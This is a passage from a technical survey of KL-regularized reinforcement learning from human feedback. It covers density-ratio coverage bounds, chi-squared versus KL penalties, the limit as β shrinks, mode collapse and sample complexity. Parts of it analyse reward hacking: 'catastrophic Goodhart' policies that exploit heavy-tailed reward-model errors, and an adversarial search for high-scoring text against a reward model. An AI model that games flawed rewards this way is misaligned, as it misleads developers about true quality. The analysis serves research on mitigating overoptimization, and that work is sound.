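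Just above the threshold, an optimum exists, but reference data cover it poorly. The average squared ratio under π_ref involves exp(2r/β), which has a finite mean only if β is above 2m. At β = 1.5m, the KL divergence of π* from π_ref is only 0.90, yet the average ratio under π* is infinite.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) call a reward heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t, multiplied by exp(st), grows without limit as t increases, for every s > 0. This means that high rewards become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref and has a finite mean, then for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an expected reward above M and a KL divergence from π_ref below ε.

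The proof constructs such a policy by taking a high threshold t and raising the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. The policy multiplies the probabilities of these responses by the same factor and scales the rest down slightly. The expected reward rises by roughly c or more, since rewards of at least t now have a total probability of c/t. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/P(r > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, while the expected reward remains higher by roughly c or more.

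For example, let P(r > t) = t⁻³ for t ≥ 1, and take t = 1,000,000 and c = 10. One in 100,000 of the policy's responses then has a reward above a million. The policy's expected reward rises by 15 and its KL divergence is about 0.0003, although its density ratio on those responses is 10¹³. Even at β = 1,000, the penalty is only about 0.3. Choosing larger c and t can make the penalized objective arbitrarily large at any β, so it has no maximum.

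The theorem matters most when the high rewards are errors. Suppose the measured reward is a response's true quality plus a heavy-tailed error, and true quality is Gaussian under π_ref with standard deviation σ. The Gibbs principle limits the rise in average quality to σ√(2 KL), which is 0.024σ for the policy above. The measured reward can thus grow without limit while true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove a similar result for selecting only responses whose reward exceeds a rising threshold, so the problem isn't specific to the KL penalty.

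Training won't necessarily find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both grow, in which case true quality might rise too. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality under π* grows without limit as β shrinks. This result needs tails lighter than exponential, because otherwise π* does not exist when β is small.

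Independence is the more doubtful assumption. In one of their examples, quality is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and a Gaussian error with standard deviation 2 is added only to responses whose quality is within one standard deviation of the mean. The error is unbiased at every level of quality and has a light tail, but almost all of the highest measured rewards go to these middling responses. Selecting for high measured reward therefore can't push average quality far above 1.

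Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly Gaussian. The evidence from Starling's rewards for random token strings was ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-reward text found a string that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the Llama model gave it a log probability of about −1,340. Returning that string 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.4 and raise the average reward by about 0.02. This is some evidence against heavy tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tail of a reward model's output is only an indirect sign of the tail of its error.

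### What clipping repairs

Clipping replaces every reward above a cap with the cap, and every reward below a floor with the floor. The range is then finite, an optimal policy exists at every positive β, and the ratio bound holds with R equal to the cap minus the floor.

But clipping doesn't correct errors within the range, and it leaves a false high reward at the cap, equal to the best genuine ones. With the earlier power-law reward and a cap of 100, one reference response in a million reaches the cap, yet at β = 5 the optimal policy returns such responses about 84% of the time. If those rewards are errors, the policy is useless even though the bound holds. A cap of 30 reduces the share at the cap to about 1%. The cap c protects the policy only if exp(c/β) is too small to offset the rarity of the responses that reach it, so developers need to choose c and β together.

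Clipping can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true reward is profit, which is heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Reversing the KL divergence

With the forward KL divergence, the objective is E_π[r] − β KL(π_ref‖π). The only part of the penalty that depends on π is −β Σ π_ref(a) ln π(a). Shifting a little probability between two responses must leave the objective unchanged at the optimum, so r(a) + βπ_ref(a)/π(a) has the same value λ for every response in the support of π_ref. Solving for π gives the formula that *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* uses:

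π(a) = βπ_ref(a)/(λ − r(a)),

where λ is at least the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The forward KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), increases when the policy takes probability away from responses that π_ref produces, but it doesn't depend on which responses outside the support of π_ref receive that probability. Suppose every response that π_ref produces has reward 0, and one response that it never produces has reward 1. If the policy gives the new response probability w, the objective is w + β ln(1 − w), which is largest at w = 1 − β. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy therefore puts 90% of its probability on a response that the reference model never produces. The density ratio π/π_ref is infinite for that response, and no reference data can show whether its reward is correct.

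Giving every response some positive probability does not help much. In the running example, where good responses have a total reference probability of 0.001 and β = 0.1, the forward-KL optimum gives them a total probability of 0.900. If their reference probability were 10⁻²⁰, the forward-KL optimum would still give them about 0.9, whereas the ordinary KL penalty would keep their probability below about 2 · 10⁻¹⁶. With an unbounded reward, the forward-KL objective also has no maximum at any β, even if the reward's tail is Gaussian, because moving a fixed amount of probability to ever higher rewards increases the penalty by only a limited amount.

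Forward KL does limit how far a response's probability can fall below its reference probability. The sum condition implies that λ is at most r_max + β, so the ratio is at least β/(β + R). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, every response keeps at least one eleventh of its reference probability, while under reverse KL it may keep as little as 0.000045 of it. For bounded rewards, the exact reverse-KL optimum still gives positive probability to every response that the reference model can produce, although a probability 22,026 times smaller may look like zero in practice. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and instead says that its optimum may give zero probability to some of those responses.

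### A chi-squared penalty

The chi-squared divergence χ² also equals the average, under π_ref, of the squared difference between the density ratio and 1. Consider the objective E_π[r] − (β/2)χ². The factor of one half makes this penalty nearly equal to β KL(π‖π_ref) when π is close to π_ref. Writing w(a) for the density ratio, the objective becomes

E_ref[w·r − (β/2)(w − 1)²],

with w ≥ 0 and E_ref[w] = 1. The optimum sets r(a) − β(w(a) − 1) equal to a constant λ wherever w is positive, so

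π(a)/π_ref(a) = max(0, 1 + (r(a) − λ)/β).

If the formula cuts no response to zero, the condition E_ref[w] = 1 makes λ the average reward E_ref[r]. Cutting negative values to zero would raise the average of w, so λ must then be higher. In either case λ ≥ E_ref[r], and hence

π(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ 1 + (r_max − E_ref[r])/β ≤ 1 + R/β.

The density ratio grows linearly with the reward rather than exponentially as it does under KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the upper limit is 11, compared with 22,026 under KL.

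A chi-squared optimum also exists under a weaker condition. Because the ratio is linear in the reward, the reward only needs finite variance under π_ref. The power-law reward from before has a variance of 0.75, so it has a chi-squared optimum at every positive β. At β = 5, that optimum raises the expected reward by 0.15.

| Penalty | Upper limit on the ratio | Lower limit | Condition on high rewards | Good responses at β = 0.1 |
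|---|---|---|---|---|
| β KL(π‖π_ref) | exp(R/β) | exp(−R/β) | finite average of exp(r/β) | 0.957 |
| β KL(π_ref‖π) | none from R and β | β/(β + R) | bounded above | 0.900 |
| (β/2)χ² | 1 + R/β | 0 | finite variance | 0.011 |

The last column refers to the running example, where a chi-squared penalty needs β ≈ 0.001 to give good responses the same probability, 0.957, that the KL penalty gives at β = 0.1. With only two reward levels, the two penalties produce the same policies at different values of β, so they can differ in more than the value of β only when there are three or more levels.

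### Whether KL is too weak against a faulty reward

We can add one faulty response to the running example. It has a reference probability of one in a million, a measured reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. Good responses still have a measured and true reward of 1. On reference data, the measured reward is an excellent proxy for the true reward, with a correlation of about 0.998.

Let y = 0.001 · exp(1/β). The KL-regularized optimum gives good responses weight y, the faulty response weight y² and all other responses a weight of about 1. Good responses therefore have probability y/(1 + y + y²), which is at most one third for any β. At β = 0.1, the optimum returns the faulty response 95% of the time. At β = 0.05, good responses have a probability of about two in a million, far below their probability under π_ref. The chi-squared optimum puts more than half of its probability on good responses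 for every β between about 0.000002 and 0.002, and more than 99% at β ≈ 0.001. At that β, the faulty response's density ratio is only about twice that of the good responses, so it stays rare.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the measured reward, or proxy, has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward under the reference policy. With σ and σ̃ for the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under π_ref, every policy that π_ref covers at least in its support satisfies

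(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) · [(proxy gain)/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)],

where both gains are relative to the reference policy.

The proof shifts and scales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under π_ref. Subtracting ρ times the true reward from the proxy leaves a remainder with variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π_ref to π changes the remainder's mean by at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²). Rearranging gives the bound. If ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 1, any proxy gain above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward also increases on average.

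No function of the KL divergence could replace χ² in this inequality, because the power-law policy's proxy gain can be arbitrarily large while its KL divergence and its gain in true quality both approach zero. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the difference by noting that KL penalizes a large ratio in proportion to its logarithm, while χ² penalizes it in proportion to the ratio itself.

If β is large enough that no response's probability drops to zero, the density ratio of the chi-squared optimum is 1 plus 1/β times the proxy's deviation from its average. Multiplying by the true reward and averaging shows that the true gain is exactly the covariance of the two rewards divided by β. The gain is therefore positive whenever the two rewards are positively correlated, even if the proxy's error has a heavy tail with finite variance. With several prompts, the covariance within prompts has to be positive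 on average, because a proxy that only scores easy prompts higher can correlate well with the true reward and still be no help in choosing between responses.

Laidlaw and colleagues show that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a problem where some policy beats the reference on both rewards, yet the right-hand side of the inequality is not positive for any policy. Their theorem therefore does not guarantee that a developer can find an improvement.

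Their fine-tuning experiment found a smaller difference between the penalties than one might expect from the theory. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller one served as the proxy. At the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the two penalties is about half the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27). The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, but most of the benefit came from using a penalty at all.

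Huang and colleagues also argue that KL is too weak, because a small KL divergence does not ensure that a reward model's accuracy on reference data carries over to a new policy. A small χ² divergence does ensure this, so a χ² penalty is a form of pessimism that penalizes policies more when the data are less informative about them.

There are still good reasons to keep KL. Its optimum has a closed form whose only unknown constant is an average over π_ref, which lets methods such as DPO train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The KL optimum also leaves every response possible, whereas the chi-squared optimum gives probability zero to every response whose reward is at most λ − β. With two equally likely responses whose rewards are 1 and 0, the chi-squared optimum drops the worse one for any β up to 0.5. If the reward estimate was wrong about that response, sampling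 from the new policy will never reveal the mistake.

The exponential also helps when the reward is accurate. Suppose good responses have probability p under the reference model. Raising that probability to one half requires β ≈ 1/ln(1/p) with a KL penalty, which is 0.145 for p = 0.001 and 0.048 for p = 10⁻⁹. With a chi-squared penalty, it requires β ≈ 2p, which is 0.002 and 2 · 10⁻⁹ for the same two values. Developers normally use one β for all prompts, and a chi-squared coefficient that suits prompts of ordinary difficulty will leave the policy almost unchanged on the hardest ones.

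Huang and colleagues add the two penalties, β KL(π‖π_ref) and (β/2)χ². The largest ratio is then of order 1 + R/β, as with chi-squared alone, and the KL term keeps every probability positive, with a lower limit of order exp(−R/β). Their algorithm χPO uses this sum, and its guarantee holds even if the KL term has a very small positive weight.

### Several reference models

With several reference models π_i and weights α_i that sum to 1, the direction of the KL divergence determines how the models combine. For reverse KL, the base of the optimal policy is the geometric mean of the models. For forward KL, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* shows that the weighted sum of penalties equals the penalty from the average model π̄ = Σ α_i π_i, up to a constant. The optimal policy is then βπ̄(a)/(λ − r(a)), which can produce any response that at least one of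 the models can produce.

The ratio bound for reverse KL holds relative to the geometric mean, so the developer would ideally collect data from that distribution. Sampling from the average model is easy, but sampling from the geometric mean is harder because taking the geometric mean of the models' next-token probabilities and rescaling at each step does not generally give the geometric mean over whole responses.

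Data from the average model do cover the optimum, at a price. Let F be the sum over all responses of the product of π_i(a)^α_i, which is the constant that normalizes the geometric mean. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the weighted arithmetic mean, so the normalized geometric mean is at most π̄(a)/F, and

π*(a)/π̄(a) ≤ exp(R/β)/F.

F equals 1 when the models are identical and falls towards 0 as they overlap less. If one model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, then F = 0.6 with equal weights. Small differences compound over a long response. If the overlap is 0.99 at every token, F is only 0.13 after 200 tokens, so coverage again depends on the length of the response. Penalizing the single KL divergence from π̄ avoids this problem, since the density ratio relative to π̄ is then at most exp(R/β).

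## The optimal policy as the KL coefficient shrinks

As β approaches zero, exp(R/β) grows without limit. With R = 1 and β = 0.01, it is about 2.7 · 10⁴³. The density ratio of the optimal policy usually stops growing long before it gets that large, because the total probability of the best responses can't exceed 1. How large the ratio gets depends on how much probability π_ref gives to responses with rewards at or near the maximum.

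### The limit with finitely many responses

Let r_max be the highest reward among the responses that π_ref can produce, and let g(a) = r_max − r(a) be the gap between that reward and the reward of response a. The density ratio of π* is largest on the best responses, where the gap is zero. In this notation, the earlier formula for that largest ratio, from rejection sampling, becomes

M(β) = 1 / E_ref[exp(−g/β)],

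and the ratio on any response a is M(β) exp(−g(a)/β).

When β falls, exp(−g/β) stays at 1 for the best responses and falls for every other response. The average therefore falls and M rises, unless all rewards are equal, in which case M is always 1. With finitely many responses, exp(−g/β) tends to 0 wherever the gap is positive, so the average tends to the best-response mass p, the probability that π_ref gives to the responses of highest reward. Hence

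M(β) ≤ 1/p for every β > 0, and M(β) → 1/p as β → 0.

In the limit, responses with a positive gap lose all their probability, and each best response a has probability π_ref(a)/p. The limit policy, written π₀ below, is therefore π_ref restricted to the best responses. These responses keep their reference proportions, so if π_ref produces one correct proof 15 times as often as another, π₀ does too. If only one response is best, π₀ always returns it, as *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) derives for image generators.

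As β shrinks, a response whose reward is below the maximum can first gain probability and then lose it. The derivative of ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] with respect to 1/β is r(a) − E_π*[r], so a response gains probability only while its reward is above the policy's average. That average rises as β falls, because its derivative with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under π*, and the response starts losing probability once the average passes its reward.

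Approaching β = 0 is different from setting β = 0, where, as in the running example, all policies that return only best responses tie. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that with 0/1 rewards each of them is a stationary point, so the gradient does not favour one over another. Any positive β breaks the tie. A policy q that returns only best responses satisfies

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π₀) + ln(1/p),

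so π₀ is the closest such policy to the reference, at a divergence of ln(1/p). Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves for 0/1 rewards that π* converges to π₀ and that KL(π₀‖π*) tends to zero. The divergence in the other direction, KL(π*‖π₀), is infinite at every positive β, because π* still gives incorrect answers some probability and π₀ gives them none. A developer therefore can't train a language model by minimizing its reverse KL divergence from π₀, even though π₀ is where the optimum is heading.

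As the KL coefficient shrinks, the soft value of a partial response approaches the highest reward that any continuation can still reach. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes this limit as ordinary dynamic programming over the tokens that π_ref can produce.

### A bound from the near-best responses

The limit 1/p is no help if the single best response has reference probability 10⁻⁶⁰. Responses that are almost as good also hold the ratio down, since they compete with the best one for probability. Let p(δ) be the probability that π_ref gives to responses whose rewards are within δ of the maximum. Each of them has exp(−g/β) ≥ exp(−δ/β), so the average is at least p(δ) exp(−δ/β), and

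M(β) ≤ exp(δ/β)/p(δ) for every δ ≥ 0.

Setting δ = 0 gives 1/p, and δ = R gives the familiar exp(R/β). Any δ from 0 to R gives a valid bound, so we can use the smallest. With δ = β, the largest ratio is at most e/p(β), or about 2.72 divided by the reference policy's probability of getting a reward within β of the best.

For example, suppose a response sampled from π_ref has reward 1 with probability 0.001, reward 0.8 with probability 0.01, and reward 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, the bound from the reward range is 22,026 and the bound from the best-response mass is 1,000. With δ = 0.2, the bound is e²/0.011 ≈ 672, and the true ratio is 417. The second-best responses have a total probability under π* of 32% at β = 0.2, 56% at β = 0.1, and 15% at β = 0.05.

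We can also write 1/M(β) exactly, as the average of p(δ) over an exponentially distributed δ with mean β, because exp(−g/β) is the probability that such a δ exceeds g. For small β, M(β) therefore depends mainly on the reference mass within a few multiples of β of the best reward.

### The running example and the crossover

In the running example, the best-response mass p is 0.001.

| β | Largest ratio M(β) | exp(1/β) | Probability of a good response | KL(π*‖π_ref) |
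|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 0.0027 | 0.001 |
| 0.145 | 497 | 989 | 0.497 | 2.74 |
| 0.1 | 957 | 22,026 | 0.957 | 6.43 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 4.9 · 10⁸ | 0.999998 | 6.91 |

At β = 1 the bound from the reward range is almost exact, but at β = 0.05 it is too high by a factor of nearly half a million. As β shrinks, the KL divergence also levels off at ln(1/p) ≈ 6.91.

With two reward levels a distance R apart, the formula for M becomes

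M(β) = 1 / [p + (1 − p) exp(−R/β)].

This is never more than the smaller of exp(R/β) and 1/p, and never less than half of it. The two limits are equal at

β = R / ln(1/p),

which is 0.145 here. Above this crossover, bad responses still make up most of the normalizer Z, which stays close to its minimum, so lowering β raises the ratio almost as fast as exp(R/β). Below it, good responses make up most of Z. Their weight then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the ratio hardly moves.

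The change from mostly bad to mostly good responses happens over a short interval. Solving for the β at which good responses have total probability μ gives, in Dymetman's formula with R restored,

β = R / [ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − p)/p)].

For p = 0.001, μ rises from 10% to 90% as β falls from 0.212 to 0.110. For p = 10⁻⁹, the same rise occurs as β falls from 0.054 to 0.044.

A single β therefore has very different effects on different prompts. At β = 0.1 and R = 1, exp(−R/β) is 0.000045. The optimal policy nearly always solves prompts whose p is well above that value and seldom solves those well below it. Dymetman argues that developers should choose μ and calculate β from it, because a value of β means little on its own. A target of 90% correct answers needs a β of about 0.23 when the reference policy is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 when it is right half the time. The developer would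 have to estimate p from a batch of reference samples, which is easy for p = 0.1 but takes thousands of samples for p = 0.001.

### Continuous responses

If responses are continuous, like the settings of a control knob, the best-response mass can be zero. Then 1/p is infinite and the ratio has no ceiling as β falls. Let π_ref be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and let r(a) = 1 − a, so the best response is a = 0 and the gap is a itself. Integrating exp(−a/β) gives

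M(β) = 1 / [β(1 − exp(−1/β))],

which is close to 1/β for small β. The largest ratio is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01, while exp(1/β) is 22,026 and 2.7 · 10⁴³. The optimal policy approaches a point mass at a = 0, which π_ref does not cover, but it gets there slowly.

How fast M grows as β shrinks depends on how much probability π_ref puts near the optimum. If p(δ) ≈ cδᵏ for small δ, the averaging formula gives M(β) ≈ 1/(cΓ(k + 1)βᵏ), where Γ(k + 1) is k! for whole numbers k. If responses fill a d-dimensional region, the reward falls off quadratically from a single interior peak, and π_ref has positive density around that peak, then k = d/2. In ten dimensions, halving β multiplies M by about 32.

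No fixed problem with bounded rewards can keep up exponential growth. Taking logarithms in the near-best bound gives

β ln M(β) ≤ δ + β ln(1/p(δ)).

For any fixed δ > 0, p(δ) is positive because r_max is the least upper bound on the rewards that π_ref can produce, so the right-hand side tends to δ as β shrinks. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, β ln M tends to zero, whereas it would stay at R if M matched exp(R/β). The bound exp(R/β) is still the best possible one that uses only R and β, because for any given β, M comes close to it in a problem whose good responses are much rarer than exp(−R/β).

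Language models have finitely many responses, but when the reward model gives finely graded scores, the optimal policy can behave as it does in the continuous case over the whole useful range of β. The top-scoring string may have a reference probability of 10⁻⁶⁰. The ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its reference probability gets near 10⁶⁰ only when β is far smaller than the differences among the top scores. Until then, the ratio depends mainly on the total reference probability of the near-best strings.

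### What the penalty costs in raw reward

The same quantities show how much reward the penalty gives up. Since M(β) = exp((r_max − V)/β), the soft value V is β ln M(β) below the maximum reward. V is also the expected reward of π* minus its penalty. Combining the two,

r_max − E_π*[r] = β [ln M(β) − KL(π*‖π_ref)] ≤ β ln(1/p).

The optimal policy thus loses at most β ln(1/p) of raw reward, meaning reward before the penalty. Comparing π* with π₀, which has reward r_max and a penalty of β ln(1/p), gives the same bound. If the best responses are extremely rare, δ + β ln(1/p(δ)) is a better bound. For many-step problems with a uniform reference policy, Liu bounds the loss by βH ln|A|, where H is the effective horizon and |A| is the number of actions. For a single step, this follows from the bound above, because a uniform reference gives the best responses a total probability of at least 1/|A|.

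In the running example, the bound is 0.69 at β = 0.1 and 0.35 at β = 0.05, while the actual losses are 0.043 and 0.000002. When there is a gap between the best reward and all the others, the loss eventually shrinks exponentially in 1/β, so the bound becomes much larger than the loss. A developer who used the bound to keep the loss to at most 0.01 would choose β = 0.0014, though β = 0.087 is small enough. With graded rewards, the loss can be proportional to β, and in the uniform example it is almost exactly β. As Liu notes, learning returns to the slow statistical rate when β is chosen only to keep this loss small.

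### Resetting the reference policy

Some training schemes replace the reference policy as they go. Suppose a developer finds the exact optimum at coefficient β, makes it the new reference, and repeats the process with the same reward. Each round multiplies the policy by exp(r/β) and rescales it, so after k rounds

π_k(a) ∝ π_ref(a) exp(k·r(a)/β).

This is the optimum of a single round at β/k with the original reference. If the coefficient differs between rounds, the values of 1/β add up. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. In the running example, good responses have a probability of 0.3% after the first round, 13% after the fifth, 52% after the seventh and 96% after the tenth. Although the penalty looks strong in every round, the final density ratio is 957. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the policy converges to π₀.

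Each policy in the sequence is still within a factor of exp(R/β) of the one before, which helps a developer who collects new data from the latest policy each time. With R = 1 and β = 1, the next policy is never more than 2.72 times as likely as the current one to give any response, and good responses become more common in the data as training goes on. If the developer also re-estimates the reward in each round, the exponents still add, so the result after k rounds is the Gibbs policy for the average reward estimate at β/k. Averaging partly cancels errors that are independent across rounds, but persistent errors accumulate.

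*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) measures the penalty from the policy that generated the data, often a slightly outdated copy of the model in training. The paper identifies the exact update as one step of mirror descent, an optimization method that penalizes distance from the last iterate instead of from a fixed starting point. Its version for whole responses follows the formula above when each step reaches its optimum. Its token-level version replaces the soft value with the average future reward under the sampling policy. The product of the updated token probabilities then generally differs from the Gibbs policy for whole responses, so the β/k rule is only a guide for this version.

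### Whether the optimum keeps several answers

Models often give less varied answers after reinforcement learning. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimal policy itself is often less varied, so the problem would remain even with perfect optimization and unlimited data. Their argument rests on the odds formula from the Bayesian reading, which multiplies the reference odds between two responses by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards.

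A small β turns slight reward differences into enormous probability ratios. For two responses that π_ref gives equally often, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. Even a difference of 0.01, which could easily be noise in a reward model, makes it 22,026 times as likely. If the higher-reward response is the rarer one under π_ref, the two are equally likely at only one value of β, which is the reward difference divided by the log of the ratio of their reference probabilities. In one simulation, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the log reference probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95. This gives β = 0.25/1.9 ≈ 0.132, and the optimal policy's preferred answer changes between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

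The optimal policy gives every response a positive probability, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in a sample, so full support is very weak evidence of diversity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) nevertheless concludes from full support that KL regularization prevents mode collapse.

When two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another cause of collapse because the optimum never raises a rare correct answer relative to a common one, though it never lowers it either. Concentration can be measured by the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples are identical, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) writes out for the Gibbs policy. As β shrinks,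 this tends to the reference policy's own collision probability among the best responses. If that limit is high, the reference already favored a few of those responses. Whether the optimum is too concentrated compared with human answers depends on the reward, the reference and the human distribution, according to the same paper.

An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues also suggests that the optimum is only part of the explanation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer. Most settled on 1, which the original model favoured. Runs that settled on 2 moved away from the optimum, since π* keeps the original preference for 1.

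Dymetman attributes this kind of collapse to policies that cannot represent π*. His example has 27 sequences of three tokens, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. The policy's choice of last token can depend only on the middle one, so the policy cannot reproduce the limit policy π₀. π₀ gives about 49% of its probability to the six correct sequences that don't repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.2 the trained policy gives 97% to the three sequences that do, and at β = 0.1 it gives 97% to a single sequence. A policy with the same restriction can come much closer to π₀, but training on the penalized objective doesn't select it. Gradient ascent also collapsed at small β when the policy could represent π₀ exactly, but starting from a solution at a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

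The running example shows why a small β makes this likely. A policy that always gives the same good response, one with reference probability 10⁻⁹, has a regularized loss of 1.39 at β = 0.1 but only 0.014 at β = 0.001. At β = 0.001, this policy scores higher than one that keeps the full variety of good responses but makes a mistake 2% of the time. An exact optimizer still approaches π₀ as β shrinks, but a real optimizer that reaches repetitive policies more easily than varied ones will incur almost no penalty for the repetition.

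A theorem by Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, concerns strategies, which are groups of responses that training tends to reinforce together. They model training as a choice among strategies, each with a fixed reward, and prove that the optimum gives at least 1 − ε of its probability to the best strategy once its lead over the second-best, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. With a KL penalty, and a reference share of ν for the best strategy, a lead of

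β [ln((1 − ν)/ν) + ln((1 − ε)/ε)]

is enough. For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.68 at β = 0.1 and 0.0068 at β = 0.001.

This result depends on treating a strategy as a single option. Suppose instead that each response has a reward of 0 or 1, and that two strategies, equally common under π_ref, succeed 60% and 50% of the time. As β shrinks, the optimal policy's probability of a failed response tends to zero, and the two strategies' shares tend to about 55% and 45%. If each strategy were a single option, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, all the probability would go to the first in the same limit. Which case applies depends on whether training can separate a strategy's successes from its failures.

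*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests KL penalties of various strengths on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On PantryPlan, a task where the original model's answers were already varied, the diversity score went from 0.91 to 0.93 with β = 0.3, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts. On MathIR, a mathematical task, the same β gave a diversity score of 0.10 and a success rate of 20.7%. A method that rehearses correct solutions found during training gave 0.04 and 81.6%. These results are roughly what we would expect from the crossover if rewards are 0 or 1, because at β = 0.3 correct answers stay in the minority under π* unless their reference probability is above about 3.4%.

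One can also change the reward so that the optimum is more varied. GX-Chen and colleagues pick a common good response z as an anchor and give every response y above a quality threshold the reward

r(z) + β ln[π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)].

The added term cancels differences in the reference policy's probabilities for good responses, so they are all equally likely under the new optimum. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs produced both answers about equally often. In a creative-writing test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.28 for the standard algorithm it modified. Its answers contained more distinct word sequences, but their semantic diversity was no higher. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related change, dividing each outcome's reward by the probability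 that the policy gives it, so that diversity no longer depends on tuning the KL penalty.

The anchored reward, however, weakens coverage. The added term widens the reward's range, so the limit on the density ratio of a good response y rises from exp(R/β) to exp(R/β) · π_ref(z)/π_ref(y). If π_ref(z) = 10⁻⁴ and π_ref(y) = 10⁻⁹, making y as likely as z requires a density ratio 100,000 times as large for y as for z. Samples from the reference model would then contain almost no information about many of the responses the new policy is meant to produce.

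## How coverage yields fast learning rates from the reference model's own samples

A developer who does not know the reward can estimate it from rated samples of π_ref and then use the Gibbs policy of the estimate. The older theory gives this policy a loss of order 1/√n after n samples, assuming that the samples cover the policy. A sharper argument gives a loss of order 1/n without a separate coverage assumption, because the density-ratio bound already guarantees coverage. The 1/n rate is multiplied by a factor of exp(R/β), which is about 2.7 when β equals R and about 22,000 when β is a tenth of R.

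### The slow rate

Write r̂ for the estimated reward, π̂ for its Gibbs policy and Δ = r̂ − r for the error on each response. The older analysis starts from the inequality in the first section, which in this notation is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ].

It then takes absolute values and bounds the two averages separately, which leads to a sample complexity of order C²/ε², where C is the assumed limit on the density ratios. Zhao and colleagues attribute this result to earlier work that applied ordinary bandit techniques and did not use the KL penalty.

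We can easily reduce the number of samples needed from C²/ε² to C/ε² by applying the density ratio to the squared error, which gives E_π|Δ| ≤ √(C · E_ref[Δ²]). But the 1/ε² factor remains, and C is still an assumption about π_ref. Even if we substitute exp(R/β) for C, the sample counts are large. For R = 1, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, C²/ε² is about 5 · 10¹² and C/ε² is about 2 · 10⁸.

Bounding the two averages separately also ignores the cancellation between them. Suppose r̂ is too high by 0.1 on every response. Both averages are then 0.1, and their difference is correctly zero, because a constant error does not change the Gibbs policy. The separate bounds add up to 0.2. More generally, a small error leaves π̂ close to π*, so the average error is nearly the same under both policies.

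### Why the loss is quadratic in the reward error

To keep the cancellation, we can follow a path of policies from π* to π̂. For t between 0 and 1, let π_t be the Gibbs policy of the reward r + tΔ. At t = 0 this is π*, and at t = 1 it is π̂. Define

Λ(t) = ln E_π*[exp(tΔ/β)].

The first derivative of Λ is E_π_t[Δ]/β, the average error under π_t divided by β. The second derivative is Var_π_t(Δ)/β². The ratio π_t(a)/π*(a) is exp(tΔ(a)/β − Λ(t)), so the loss of π_t is

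β KL(π_t‖π*) = t E_π_t[Δ] − βΛ(t).

Differentiating the right-hand side with respect to t produces E_π_t[Δ] twice, with opposite signs, and leaves (t/β) Var_π_t(Δ). The loss is zero at t = 0, so integrating up to t = 1 gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t Var_π_t(Δ) dt.

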